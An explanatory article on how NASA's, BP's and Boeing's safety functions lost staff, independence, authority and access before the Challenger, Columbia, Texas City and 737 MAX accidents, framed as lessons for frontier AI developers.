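# How safety functions weakened before disasters in aviation, spaceflight and energy, and what carries over to AI developers

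## What does a safety function do, and how can it weaken?

A safety function consists of the people and procedures an organization uses to find dangers and check the decisions of those who design, build or operate its technology. It is normally separate from line managers, who are responsible for output, cost and schedule. Before several disasters, the safety function had shrunk, had come under the managers it was supposed to check, or had no representative present when the important decision was made. Investigators found weaknesses of this kind at NASA before the losses of the space shuttles Challenger and Columbia, at the oil company BP before an explosion at its Texas City refinery, and at Boeing before two crashes of its 737 MAX airliner and the later blowout of a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit.

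The same thing can happen at frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Several have published a safety framework, a policy on the dangers the company tests for and what it will do when it finds them.

### What the staff do, and why they stand apart

*The Silent Safety Program*, a chapter of the 1986 report by the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, describes how NASA divided the work of its safety function among three groups. Safety staff planned how to prevent accidents, searched for hazards and assessed which risks were acceptable. Reliability engineers worked out whether components would perform as planned. Quality assurance staff set procedural controls, assessed inspection programs and helped report problems. Quality assurance is the narrowest of these jobs. It mainly checks that workers built the product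 as designed, so a badly designed part can pass every inspection.

Decisions depend on reliability work, even though it sounds clerical. For each Shuttle component, engineers went through the ways it could fail, assumed the worst effect each time, and assigned a category. Criticality 1 meant that the failure of that one component could destroy the vehicle or kill the crew. Criticality 1R meant the same outcome, but only if a backup failed too. Categories 2 and 2R covered loss of the mission, and category 3 covered everything else. A component without a fail-safe design went into Criticality 1 and could fly only with a waiver, which somebody had to sign. A single wrong letter can mislead a manager, who reads "1R" on a problem report and believes that a backup exists. Most of the problem reports on the booster joint whose failure destroyed Challenger were wrongly marked 1R.

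Checking hardware against its specification is the easier half of the job. The harder half, for which the Commission used the term "watch dog", is making sure that engineers use sound judgment when the hardware has problems. That includes comparing problems across flights, since a scorched seal may look like a fluke until it turns up on every second flight.

Organizations keep the safety function separate from line management because program managers have deadlines and budgets to meet. If a program manager also decides whether to waive a safety requirement, each decision sets that requirement against a deadline people keep asking about. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, in *Report Volume I* (2003), thought it crucial to take this decision away from program managers and wanted to give it to a technical authority, an engineering body outside line management that owns the technical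 requirements and alone can waive them.

The Board used two U.S. Navy programs as models. The Navy started SUBSAFE, its program against submarine flooding, two months after it lost the USS Thresher in 1963. SUBSAFE's program managers can change a requirement only if both the body with final authority over technical requirements and the body that verifies compliance agree. Naval Reactors, which is responsible for the Navy's nuclear propulsion, had logged more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident by 2003. Its engineers are responsible for safety as well as technical requirements, rather than leaving safety to a separate oversight office. The record is impressive, but the Board picked these programs because they had done well, and a fleet of reactors in constant use is not much like a spacecraft that flew about five times a year.

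Separation also has a drawback. Proponents of normal accident theory, a school of thought about hazardous technology, argue that complexity itself causes accidents, and each added layer of checking makes an organization more complex. The Board accepted part of this argument and warned NASA that adding another protective layer is not always the best choice.

### Five things a safety function needs

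To do its job, a safety function needs staff, independence, authority to stop work, access to information, and a role in decisions. Managers can remove any one of these while keeping the office on the organization chart.

Staffing is the easiest part of a safety function to measure. Budget cuts reduce it, and so does attrition, which is less visible. Headcount can mislead unless it is compared with the workload. At NASA's Marshall center, which managed the Shuttle's boosters, the safety workforce was shrinking before Challenger while the flight rate was rising. Experience matters too, and headcount doesn't measure it. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that safety careers at NASA had lost prestige, which gives good engineers a reason to work elsewhere.

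A safety function is independent when line management does not control its reporting, its funding or its staff's careers. Moving its reporting line can end that independence in one step. At NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, the head of reliability and quality assurance reported to the director who oversaw the development of Shuttle hardware. Financial dependence is less visible, because a safety manager may report outside line management and still rely on it for money. NASA created a new headquarters safety office after Challenger, but the U.S. General Accounting Office pointed out in 1990 that the safety offices at its field centers still drew most of their funds from the activities they had to check.

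Authority to stop work is usually lost when someone narrows the mandate from approving to advising, or when it stays in the rules but nobody uses it. It is seldom formally revoked. NASA officials told the Columbia Accident Investigation Board that any employee could halt an operation at the first hint of trouble, but the Board concluded that this was not true in practice. In 2002, a task force had proposed a firmer arrangement in which each launch would need three keys, held by NASA, the operating contractor and an independent safety body. The safety body could then block any launch by withholding its key. The Board thought the scheme imperfect but agreed that an independent body should have the power to stop flight preparations.

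A safety function also needs information about the work it checks. NASA distinguishes oversight (direct inspection of the work) from insight (review of a contractor's data and metrics). Moving from oversight to insight makes the checkers depend on what the contractor writes down. Reporting rules matter as much. In 1983, NASA stopped requiring project managers at its centers to report flight safety problems to the Shuttle program office. The U.S. National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported in *Boeing's Inadequate 'Training, Guidance and Oversight' Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout* that Boeing had no proper record of the work on the Alaska Airlines door plug, so nobody from quality assurance inspected the plug after workers closed it.

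Even a well-informed safety office achieves little if its staff are absent when managers make decisions. On the evening before the Challenger launch, NASA and its booster contractor held a teleconference on whether to fly. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, "no one thought to invite a safety representative". Safety staff can be excluded in this way without anyone ordering it, and the organization chart will not show it.

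Merging or breaking up a safety group can take away several of these things at once. In 1981 NASA merged its Shuttle crew safety panel into another group, but that group did not take on the panel's members or functions. After BP merged with the oil company Amoco in 1999, it broke up Amoco's central safety organization and delegated many of its tasks to the business segments. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board, in *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), found that the change saved money and that the staff concerned with major accidents no longer reported to senior refinery executives. An outside panel led by former Secretary of State James Baker described what remained as "a number of weak process safety voices".

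The managers who made these changes usually had an ordinary reason. NASA had declared the Shuttle operational and seems to have expected routine flying to need less checking. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident thought more flights required more checking, because there was more hardware to prepare and there were more anomalies to understand before the next launch. Not every reorganization weakens a safety function, though. A small office that takes part in the launch meeting may well check more than a large one that doesn't.

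### Process safety and personal safety

A safety function can also focus on the wrong danger. Personal safety concerns everyday worker injuries such as falls, cuts and burns, while process safety concerns rare, large releases of energy or toxic material. The usual measure of personal safety is the number of recordable injuries a year per 100 full-time workers. At a site with 1,800 employees, one more injury raises that figure by about 0.06, but a corroding pipe does not affect it until the pipe bursts and injures someone.

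In July 2004 the managers of BP's Texas City refinery reported a "best ever" injury rate to a visiting executive. Eight months later an explosion there killed 15 people. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board concluded that the low injury rate had given BP a misleading picture of process safety, which needs its own measures. These include leading indicators, which are figures that should worsen before an accident. One example is the share of equipment inspections that are overdue.

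### What investigators can establish

Official bodies investigated all five of the main cases. Indonesia led the inquiry into the first of the two 737 MAX crashes, Lion Air flight 610, which killed all 189 people aboard, according to *Accredited representative to NTSC investigation of collision with terrain*, a notice from the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), which took part in the inquiry. The door plug blowout killed nobody, but seven passengers and one flight attendant had minor injuries, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025).

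| Case | Date | Deaths | Investigating body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space shuttle Challenger | 28 January 1986 | 7 | Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident |
| Space shuttle Columbia | 1 February 2003 | 7 | Columbia Accident Investigation Board |
| BP Texas City refinery | 23 March 2005 | 15 | U.S. Chemical Safety Board |
| Boeing 737 MAX: Lion Air 610 and Ethiopian Airlines 302 | 29 October 2018 and 10 March 2019 | 189 and 157 | Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee; Ethiopia's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau |
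| Door plug, Alaska Airlines 1282 | 5 January 2024 | 0 | NTSB |

Investigators can come close to certainty about the physical cause of an accident. For Columbia, five separate lines of analysis, from sensor data to reconstructed debris, led to the same breach in the left wing. Investigators can also establish a good deal about the organization, including who reported to whom, how many people an office had, who received a problem report, and who was in a meeting. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board examined more than 30,000 documents and held more than 200 formal interviews. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board reviewed about as many documents for Texas City and held 370 interviews. But nobody can rerun the launch or the refinery startup with a stronger safety office to see whether the outcome would change.

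So the wording of a finding matters. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets the standards for air accident inquiries, distinguishes causes from contributing factors. In ICAO's *Annex 13* (2016), causes are the actions, omissions, events or conditions that led to the accident. Contributing factors are those whose absence would have made the accident less likely or its consequences milder. An older text, which ICAO quoted in a 2008 working paper, was stricter, counting something as a cause only if the accident would not have happened, or would have done less harm, without it. A weak safety office counts as a contributing factor fairly easily, since investigators need only judge that a better one would have made the accident less likely. It is much harder to show that a better one would have prevented the accident.

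Accident investigators differ in how they assign causes. American investigators name a probable cause and then the factors that contributed to it. The NTSB's *In-flight structural failure, Alaska Airlines flight 1282* gives the probable cause of the door plug accident as Boeing's failure to provide its workers with adequate training, guidance and oversight, and the contributing factor as ineffective surveillance by the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration. The Indonesian report on Lion Air 610 instead lists nine contributing factors, according to *Lion Air Flight 610* (Molloy, 2019). *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance* (Karmini and Mason) quotes an investigator who said that if any one of the nine had been absent, the crash might not have happened.

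The international federation of airline pilots, IFALPA, wants accident reports to stop using the word "cause". Its *Removal of "Causes" in Final Reports of Annex 13 Investigations* (2023) argues that journalists often read only the paragraph under that heading, and that the public then reduces a complicated accident to a few avoidable errors and looks for someone to punish. Pilots have a stake in this, since their own errors could easily be listed there, but investigators in Australia, Brazil, New Zealand and several other countries already do without the word. A report does not assign guilt, whichever term it uses. ICAO makes prevention the sole objective of an inquiry, and the U.S. rule, which FindLaw's *Nature of investigation* reproduces, excludes blame and liability from the purposes of an NTSB investigation.

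Spacecraft and refineries fall outside the ICAO rules, and their investigators choose their own approach. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board objected to inquiries that stop at the broken part and the person nearest to it, because they lead only to replacing the part and retraining the person. It gave organizational causes as much weight as the foam that struck the wing. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board followed that model for Texas City and separated immediate causes, such as a mechanical failure or an operator's error, from underlying ones. Fixing an underlying cause can prevent many different accidents, whereas fixing an immediate one only keeps the identical accident from happening again.

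This is a sensible rule for deciding what to repair. It is weaker as proof of what caused an accident, because a fault can be worth fixing even if the accident would have happened without it. An inquiry also begins with an accident, so it leaves out organizations that weakened their safety offices in the same way but had no accident.

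## Why was NASA's safety staff absent from the Challenger launch decision?

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the Shuttle's solid rocket motors, advised NASA not to launch Challenger the next morning because the weather would be too cold. They argued by telephone with managers at NASA's Marshall center, and after more than two hours Thiokol's managers withdrew the advice. Nobody from NASA's safety staff took part. The Rogers Commission, the presidential inquiry into the accident, heard many hours of testimony before it realized that no witness had mentioned the safety staff. The Mission Management Team, which made the key decisions during the countdown, had no safety representative either.

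By 1986, NASA's safety staff played such a small part in decisions about the boosters that leaving them out was normal. There is no sign that anyone excluded them on purpose.

### The joint and the teleconference

Dunar and Waring's *The Challenger Accident* (1999), a chapter of NASA's history of the Marshall center, describes the joint and the call in detail. Thiokol shipped each motor by rail in segments, which workers at Kennedy Space Center in Florida assembled. Two rubber O-rings, each about a quarter of an inch thick, sealed each joint between these segments, known as a field joint, and putty shielded the rings from the burning gas. At ignition, gas pressure was supposed to push the first ring into the gap between the steel parts and seal it. The same pressure bent the joint open, so the ring had to move quickly. If it failed, the second ring might no longer be touching the metal.

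Rubber stiffens in the cold and springs back more slowly. In bench tests in 1985, a rubber ring at 75°F (24°C) lost contact with the metal for 2.4 seconds. A ring at 50°F (10°C) had still not regained contact when the engineers stopped the test after ten minutes.

On the call, Thiokol's engineers wanted NASA to wait until the air reached 53°F (12°C), the temperature at its coldest launch so far, in January 1985. The forecast for launch time was 29°F (−2°C). On the January 1985 flight, hot gas had blown past the first O-ring in two field joints and left jet-black soot, which the engineers took as a sign that the ring had nearly failed. Marshall's managers answered that gas had also blown past a ring on a flight in October 1985, at 75°F, so temperature could hardly be the cause. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project at Marshall, said that NASA had no launch rule on joint temperature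 and that the eve of a launch was a bad time to create one. Roger Boisjoly, Thiokol's O-ring expert, could not quantify the danger.

Thiokol asked for five minutes to confer off the line and took thirty. A senior executive told the vice president for engineering to "take off your engineering hat and put on your management hat", and the company then recommended launching.

Thiokol staff later complained that the call had reversed the usual burden of proof. Normally a contractor had to prove that its hardware was ready to fly, but that night they felt they had to prove that it wasn't. Marshall's managers denied this. They said they had asked hard questions, as they always did, and George Hardy, the senior Marshall engineer on the call, had said that he would not launch against the contractor's advice. Whichever side is right, the call included no safety officer, who would have been the obvious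 person to demand proof that the launch was safe.

### How the safety function had weakened

During Apollo, NASA ran an extensive safety program with deliberate overlaps. By 1986, the chief engineer at headquarters had a staff of only 20 to handle safety, reliability and quality assurance across the whole agency. NASA hoped to fly the Shuttle 24 times a year. According to the Rogers Commission, one of the 20 spent 25 percent of their time on the Shuttle's reliability and quality, and another spent 10 percent, which adds up to about a third of one full-time job.

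Most safety staff worked at the field centers, where they often answered to the people they checked. At Marshall, the safety staff who understood the boosters worked for the managers developing them. At Kennedy, most safety offices reported to supervisors responsible for getting the Shuttle ready to fly. Johnson Space Center in Houston, home of the Shuttle program office, had many safety engineers with more distance from the booster managers, but they lacked expertise in Marshall's hardware. Johnson's safety director, cited in the General Accounting Office's *Space Program Safety* (1990), said that safety offices had already depended on program funding before Challenger, and warned that "he who controls the funds also determines the content of the activity".

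Much of the information also stopped in 1983, when NASA dropped the requirement to report flight safety problems to the program office in Houston. Project managers then had to report only on hardware that projects shared and on the interfaces between projects' equipment. Martin Raines, the director of safety, reliability and quality assurance at Johnson, had requested the change. He said in 1986 that he had wanted to streamline the system because the old requirements were not productive once the Shuttle was operational. The Rogers Commission found it hard to understand why he had proposed the change, and harder still to understand why the program office had approved it. Only one copy of Marshall's monthly problem reports for 1984 and 1985 went to Johnson, to an engineer in the flight control division. No one in Johnson's safety directorate was on the mailing list.

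Some reporting duties survived, but NASA had scattered them across many documents, and Marshall did not always follow them. After a flight in April 1985, Thiokol took apart a nozzle joint, where the motor meets its exhaust nozzle, and found that the first O-ring had never sealed and that hot gas had eroded the second. Marshall imposed a launch constraint, a formal bar on flying until someone fixed the problem or showed it to be safe. Mulloy waived the constraint for each of the next six flights, including Challenger's last. The rules still required Marshall to tell Houston about launch constraints, but nobody at Marshall reported this one.

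The Rogers Commission thought the Shuttle's crew safety panel, which was outside the booster project, might have identified the kind of problem that destroyed Challenger. The panel had 14 members, from four NASA centers and the Air Force, and met 24 times between 1974 and 1978. NASA had intended it only for the design, development and test phases, and it had effectively stopped working by 1980, a year before NASA formally merged it into another group. After that, in the Commission's view, the Shuttle program had no focal point for flight safety. It is hard to judge whether the panel would have caught the problem, because it stopped meeting before the first Shuttle flew in 1981 and never had to deal with an O-ring damaged in flight. NASA still had an outside committee, the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, set up after the Apollo fire of 1967. Its members examined the Shuttle's tires, brakes,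 fuel tank and much else, but the Commission found no sign that they ever looked at the booster joint in detail.

After NASA declared the Shuttle operational in 1982, the safety offices at Marshall Space Flight Center shrank by attrition, and NASA headquarters reorganized its safety offices several times. The House Committee on Science and Technology, in *Investigation of the Challenger Accident* (1986), thought "operational" was the wrong word for a vehicle that needed unique preparations for every flight. NASA's safety staff could no longer keep up with the flight schedule. Someone had found O-ring damage from the flight before Challenger's, but nobody had entered it in the problem-tracking system by the time Challenger lifted off.

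### What the 70 percent cut counts

The often-repeated figure that NASA cut its quality staff by 70 percent between 1970 and 1985 seems to come from a single NASA count, so the sources that give it do not confirm each other. Time magazine reported that Senator Albert Gore made the figure public in 1986. He repeated it at a 1990 hearing on the Hubble Space Telescope and the Space Shuttle problems, where he credited it to NASA and added that Marshall had lost 87 percent of its quality control employees. The House Committee on Science and Technology gave 71 percent, which left about 500 professionals, and cited NASA's chief engineer's office and NASA's answer to a member's question.

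The House Committee's count covers only the safety, reliability and quality assurance staff whom NASA employed directly. It leaves out the contractors' own inspectors and the Defense Department staff who did many of NASA's inspections. Some contractors had added people. Rocketdyne, which built the Shuttle's main engines, had raised its quality assurance staff to nearly 40 percent of its manufacturing staff. So the number of people inspecting Shuttle hardware probably fell by less than 70 percent. The big loss was among NASA's own employees, who could question a contractor without risking their jobs.

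NASA attributed the drop in safety staff after 1970 to the end of its in-house flight programs and to transfers of work within the centers. Some of the drop would surely have come with the end of Apollo, which flew its last Moon mission in 1972. But the safety staff shrank faster than NASA as a whole, which went from about 36,000 employees to 22,000, a fall of 39 percent. At that rate, about 1,050 safety staff would have remained, roughly twice the actual number. This comparison is rough because the Committee did not date the 36,000 figure. The figures also cover only the start and end of the period, so they don't show how much of the cut followed Apollo directly and how much came once the Shuttle was flying.

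NASA told the House Committee that its review had found no missed quality check that might have contributed to the accident. The Committee disagreed. A quality representative at Thiokol had checked off the tests of how temperature affects the O-rings as satisfactorily completed, but nobody had ever run them. A larger staff might not have helped, since the representative was there and signed.

### The trend nobody plotted

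Even a small safety staff could have made a simple chart of O-ring problems by flight. In the first nine Shuttle flights, one field joint had a damaged or leaking O-ring. From the tenth flight, in early 1984, to the twenty-fifth, which was Challenger's, more than half of the flights had the same problem. Wiley Bunn, Marshall's quality director, told the Rogers Commission that his people had the data and only had to assemble it, after which it "just jumps off the page at you".

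The Commission suspected that the leak check contributed to the ring damage. After assembling a joint, workers pumped gas into the space between the two rings to see whether they held. Low pressure was a poor test because the putty could hold it even if a ring was bad, so from the tenth flight NASA raised the pressure in the field joints from 100 to 200 pounds per square inch. The higher pressure sometimes blew holes through the putty, and at ignition hot gas jetted through those holes onto the ring. The pattern was clearest in the nozzle joints, where Dunar and Waring report ring damage on 12 percent of flights at a test pressure of 50 pounds per square inch, 56 percent at 100 and 88 percent at 200. Yet in mid-1985 Jesse Moore, the headquarters official in charge of space flight, heard in a review that raising the pressure would fix the problem. Nobody told him that workers had been using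 the higher pressure since about the time the field joint damage became common.

NASA had also switched to a different putty, a new contractor was managing booster assembly, and Kennedy had stopped inspecting O-rings on site. A chart of damage over time would have given engineers reason to ask what was causing the damage, but it would not have shown the cause. Dunar and Waring conclude that leak-check pressure explains the damage in the nozzle joints, while temperature explains it in the field joints, the type that failed on Challenger. A safety engineer who followed the Commission's reasoning might therefore have raised the alarm about the joints without warning about cold weather.

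A chart of field joint damage against launch temperature would have been useful on 27 January. Of the 24 earlier flights, 20 had launched at 66°F (19°C) or above, and three of those had field joint problems. All four flights below 63°F (17°C) had problems. Thiokol's engineers faxed handwritten charts to NASA that evening, but none plotted damage against temperature, and the argument centered on two flights, launched at 53°F and 75°F. The 17 flights without field joint damage had all launched in warm weather, and they seem not to have been discussed. Four cold flights make a small sample, and all four returned safely, but the forecast was 24°F below the coldest of them.

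### Would a safety officer have changed the decision?

The Rogers Commission thought that an effective safety organization could have prevented the accident. Arnold Aldrich, the Shuttle program manager, had testified that five failures of communication or organization contributed to the launch decision. The Commission traced four of them to faults in the safety program: missing reporting requirements, poor trend analysis, wrong criticality labels, and the safety staff's absence from critical discussions. It recommended a separate safety office reporting directly to the head of the agency, which NASA set up the same year.

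If the Commission is right, a safety officer on the call would have known that the field joint had no dependable backup and would have had the record of damage at hand. The officer would have asked Thiokol and Marshall to prove that the joint would seal at 29°F, and they had no test to cite. If that failed, the officer could have telephoned Aldrich. Mulloy and a colleague spoke to Aldrich that night about ice on the launch pad but did not mention the O-rings. On this account, the launch would have been postponed to a warmer day.

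In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), sociologist Diane Vaughan instead concluded that managers had largely followed the rules, including those for waivers, and sincerely believed that the joint was an acceptable risk. She had expected to find that they broke rules to keep to the schedule. She attributed their belief to what she called normalization of deviance, in which people gradually come to accept anomalies as normal because earlier ones did no harm.

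Marshall came to accept damage to the joint's O-rings in stages. Its original standard allowed no erosion. When the second Shuttle flight, in 1981, came back with a scorched ring, engineers blamed the putty and decided to refrigerate it before assembly. In early 1984 a ring lost 0.050 of its 0.250 inches. Engineers calculated that a ring could lose at most 0.090 inches on the next flight, and in a laboratory test one had still sealed with 0.095 inches missing. Marshall's review board agreed to fly, accepting that much damage with a margin of 0.005 inches. Each safe return became evidence for the next launch, and by late 1985 Mulloy was presenting new damage to headquarters as within previous experience. On 23 January 1986, five days before the accident, a Marshall report listed the O-ring problem as closed because Thiokol had filed a plan to fix it. The booster managers later called the closure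 an error.

Vaughan's account implies that a safety officer on the call would probably have agreed to launch. The officer would have read the same reviews as everyone else, asked whether the launch broke any rule, and learned that there was no rule on joint temperature.

NASA's safety staff had behaved much as this account would predict. The quality organization, engineering and project management all had to approve each waiver of the launch constraint, and they approved all six. The safety director at Johnson Space Center had asked for less reporting. Bunn admitted that his people "kept sticking" the wrong criticality on problem reports. The House Committee on Science and Technology found that safety engineers mainly checked whether others had done the prescribed tests and analyses. They had neither the staff nor the expertise to challenge the design engineers' judgment that the erosion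 was manageable.

The Committee also thought the Rogers Commission had overemphasized poor communication. Managers at every level had heard about the problem with the joint, and the Committee blamed years of poor technical decisions by people who did not understand how serious it was. It found no evidence that telling senior managers about the teleconference would have changed the outcome.

Safety staff would also have found it awkward to speak up. Ben Powers, a Marshall motor engineer, told his boss during the discussions that it was too cold to launch. His boss did not pass this on, and Powers took it no further because "you don't override your chain of command". A quality officer from Marshall would have been in a similar position, because Marshall's quality director reported to the head of Science and Engineering, whose deputy, Hardy, told Thiokol's engineers that their reasoning appalled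 him.

Vaughan's account also has problems. Marshall broke at least one rule when it kept the launch constraint from Houston, and the House Committee thought that the director of Marshall's Shuttle projects office may have broken another by not reporting the teleconference to headquarters. Dunar and Waring agree with Vaughan that Marshall's managers were sincere, but they rely partly on interviews and testimony given after the accident, when the managers had a strong reason to say they had thought the joint was safe.

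Not everyone shared the belief. Two Marshall engineers, Leon Ray and John Miller, called the design "completely unacceptable" in 1979. In 1980, a NASA committee reviewing the motor before the first flight recommended test firings at 40 to 90°F and tests that pushed the joint until it failed. NASA began flying without running that program. People outside the booster project had asked roughly the right question six years before the accident, but they could not delay a flight until it was answered.

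The Commission had in mind a safety officer from a well-staffed, independent office that had been tracking O-ring damage since 1984, while Vaughan described one from the office NASA actually had. That officer would have joined the teleconference with the wrong labels and no chart of past flights, and would very likely have gone along with the launch, so an invitation would have changed little by itself. A stronger office would have had its best chance to intervene in 1984 or 1985, when there was still time to plot the flights and run the cold tests. Even then, its staff would have had to treat the damage as a warning while every flight was returning safely, and they would have needed the authority to stop the next one.

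## Why did NASA's rebuilt safety office fail before Columbia?

When foam from the fuel tank hit Columbia's left wing in January 2003, NASA had a headquarters safety office, set up after Challenger, whose head reported directly to the agency's administrator. Safety staff were also in the groups that discussed the damage, but they said very little. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board had expected to find a vigorous safety organization and instead found much the same silence that the Rogers Commission had described 17 years earlier.

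The new office set policy, but the people who did the checking worked at the field centers and got most of their funding from the Shuttle program. During the 1990s, NASA also cut the Shuttle workforce and handed many inspections to a contractor.

### An office without authority or money

The Rogers Commission wanted the new office to have direct authority over safety work throughout NASA, enough staff to oversee it, and independence from the programs. In July 1986 NASA's administrator, James Fletcher, created the office and abolished the post of chief engineer, who had been in charge of safety. The office's first head quickly started studies of in-flight anomalies, overtime and the shortage of spare parts.

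But each human space flight center kept its own safety organization, which reported to the center's director. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, the head of the headquarters office handled policy, advice, coordination and budgets, but did not run the safety work. *Space Shuttle Accident* (1987), an early outside review by the General Accounting Office, still found that NASA had addressed or was addressing the intent of all 39 of the Commission's recommendations.

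Three years later, GAO reviewed how the field centers' safety organizations were funded. They had about $124 million for fiscal year 1990, and more than 90 percent of it came from the projects they oversaw or from the headquarters offices that supervised those projects. At Marshall, the headquarters safety office supplied only $1.1 million of the $13.4 million, and only for specific tasks. Officials at Johnson said that the space station project had significantly underfunded safety work and then refused a request for more money, so they drew on other funds to keep a "minimal" program going.

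GAO recommended that NASA put all this money under the headquarters safety office. According to Johnson's safety director, every center except Goddard Space Flight Center favored central funding. Goddard's safety managers said they had never had trouble getting funds. They also said that project managers had primary responsibility for safety and could properly pay for overseeing it. NASA's leaders took a similar view. They argued that project managers who no longer paid for safety would leave safety decisions to headquarters, and that competing for funds forced everyone to set priorities. They also said central funding would require many more administrators. GAO doubted this, since $124 million was about 1 percent of NASA's research and development budget. It also thought that someone above the project offices should weigh a project's needs against the cost of overseeing it.

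NASA had a reasonable case in 1990, because GAO had found no instance in which the funding arrangement made safety work less effective. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board later overstated GAO's criticism. It quoted GAO as concluding that NASA "did not have an independent and effective safety organization", but in GAO's report those words summarize the Rogers Commission's view of NASA before Challenger. GAO itself found that the center offices "were not entirely independent". NASA had still not centralized the funding when Columbia flew.

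### Buying safety from the people next door

NASA staff spoke of programs "buying" safety services from a center, and a program's budget affected how much it could buy. The Shuttle program manager was responsible for the Shuttle's overall safety but had a safety staff of one, so he relied on the safety office at Johnson Space Center for the rest of the work.

The Shuttle program paid the safety office at Johnson Space Center for support that the program's safety manager did not always get. The NASA Office of Inspector General's *Space Shuttle Program Management Safety Observations* (2001) put the payments at about $13 million a year, though program managers could produce no documents to support that figure. The office's Shuttle division had 22 civil servants and 120 contractor staff, but the inspectors found that the office was not giving the safety manager the help that NASA's rules required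 for overseeing the Shuttle's main contractor. Managers disputed some of the findings but accepted the recommendations.

Headquarters in effect asked the chief of that Shuttle division for an independent assessment of his own work. Before each launch, NASA's safety organizations held their own review, the Pre-launch Assessment Review, to tell the head of the headquarters safety office about any concerns before that office signed the certificate that the Shuttle was ready to fly. The division chief ran this review on behalf of headquarters. He also led the center's safety staff for the Shuttle and served as the Shuttle program's own manager for safety, reliability and quality assurance. A chart by the Columbia Accident Investigation Board shows him in four roles across the center, the program and headquarters.

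The headquarters office's strongest formal power was probably its signature on that certificate, which depended partly on this review. But the Shuttle program did not officially recognize the review as a requirement. At Kennedy, managers had moved safety staff into the directorate that prepared Shuttles for flight, which made the staff even more dependent on the program. The Board worried that quality inspectors there would grow too familiar with the work they were checking.

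### From oversight to insight

In early 1991, less than three years after the Shuttle returned to flight, NASA set out to save 3 to 5 percent of the Shuttle budget each year for five years. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, in *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003), attributed the effort partly to a feeling that NASA had overreacted to the Rogers Commission and that layers of inspection had produced a bloated safety program.

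Daniel Goldin, who became administrator in 1992, admired W. Edwards Deming, a management theorist who held that checks and balances inside an organization are unnecessary and sometimes harmful, because the people doing the work should bear the main responsibility for its quality. Goldin rejected the charge that he was sacrificing safety for efficiency. He also had little money to work with. The Shuttle budget lost about 40 percent of its purchasing power in a decade, and from 1994 the White House made NASA cover the space station's cost overruns from its human space flight budget, where the Shuttle was the only other large program.

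In March 1995 a committee led by Christopher Kraft, a veteran of early space flight, called the Shuttle "a mature and reliable system". It advised NASA to hand Shuttle operations to a single company, oversee them much less, and cut safety and quality staff "without reducing safety". At the time, 56 firms held 86 Shuttle contracts. On 1 October 1996 NASA signed the Space Flight Operations Contract with United Space Alliance, a joint venture of Lockheed Martin and Rockwell, whose half Boeing bought that December. The company had to meet safety conditions before it could earn any performance fee, and it kept 35 percent of any costs it saved.

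Under its contract with United Space Alliance, NASA moved from "oversight" to "insight". The company took over many inspections that NASA employees had done, and NASA monitored its work through reviews, audits and metrics. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that experienced NASA engineers changed jobs as a result. Less experienced engineers moved into management roles just as monitoring the contractor became more demanding.

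| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA employees on the Shuttle | 3,781 (1993) | 1,718 (2002) | −55% |
| Of these, at headquarters | 120 (1993) | 12 (2002) | −90% |
| Contractor staff on the Shuttle | 26,310 (1993) | 15,744 (2002) | −40% |
| Government inspection points, Marshall | 49,000 (1990) | 13,700 (2002) | −72% |
| Contractor inspections, Marshall | 821,000 (1990) | 461,000 (2002) | −44% |

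The inspection figures are more direct evidence than the staff figures, which cover everyone who worked on the Shuttle and so don't show how many safety jobs NASA lost. At Marshall, government inspections fell much faster than contractor inspections. Kennedy cut its government inspections by more than 80 percent, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board.

The inspections that remained at Kennedy recorded almost no problems. Quality managers discouraged inspectors from rejecting the contractor's work and told them to help fix problems instead, which left no record. Between October 2000 and March 2003, inspectors recorded 20 rejections in 141,127 inspections, or about one in 7,000. The Board considered that rate statistically improbable, and technicians and inspectors told its investigators that they doubted it too. Anyone at NASA who relied on these metrics to judge the contractor's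 work would have thought it nearly flawless. Meanwhile, workers were finding parts stamped "ground test only" in Shuttles, some of them after the parts had flown.

The Board judged these quality assurance problems serious but unrelated to the loss of Columbia. NASA already knew that the tank shed foam but mistakenly considered the foam harmless, and more inspections of workmanship would not have corrected that mistake.

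Another cut probably mattered more. From 2001, the Shuttle program required Boeing to analyze hazards only within each subsystem, and no longer across the whole vehicle. Debris from the tank hitting the orbiter involves two subsystems, so that hazard was easy to miss. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board also found that the office responsible for integrating the Shuttle's parts covered everything except the orbiter, and that no office had continuous responsibility for the foam from this part of the tank.

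### The warnings, and some reassurance

People inside and close to NASA objected early. In May 1995 the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, NASA's outside safety committee, wrote that calling the Shuttle mature "smacks of a complacency which may lead to serious mishaps". That August, José Garcia, a senior engineer at Kennedy Space Center, wrote to President Clinton to warn that NASA was dismantling a system in which a government team and a contractor team checked each other's work on each Shuttle.

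Bryan O'Connor, who ran the Shuttle program at headquarters, opposed a different change. NASA had moved the program's management from Johnson to headquarters after Challenger, and Goldin moved it back in 1996. O'Connor argued that this restored the flawed structure from before Challenger, and he resigned when he lost. In 2002 he returned to lead the headquarters safety office, and a new administrator moved the program back to headquarters the same year. NASA had reversed this change before Columbia's last flight, so it is a weaker explanation for the accident than the funding or the contract.

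Official reviews in the same period were reassuring. GAO's *Space Shuttle* (1996) found that NASA had created an open culture in which people could discuss safety concerns and raise them with higher management. In November 1996 the advisory panel, so critical the year before, reviewed the new contract and concluded that streamlining had not "inadvertently created unacceptable flight or ground risks". The contract was about a month old, so the panel could judge only the plans and the first steps. Over the next three years, the number of NASA employees on the Shuttle fell by almost another third.

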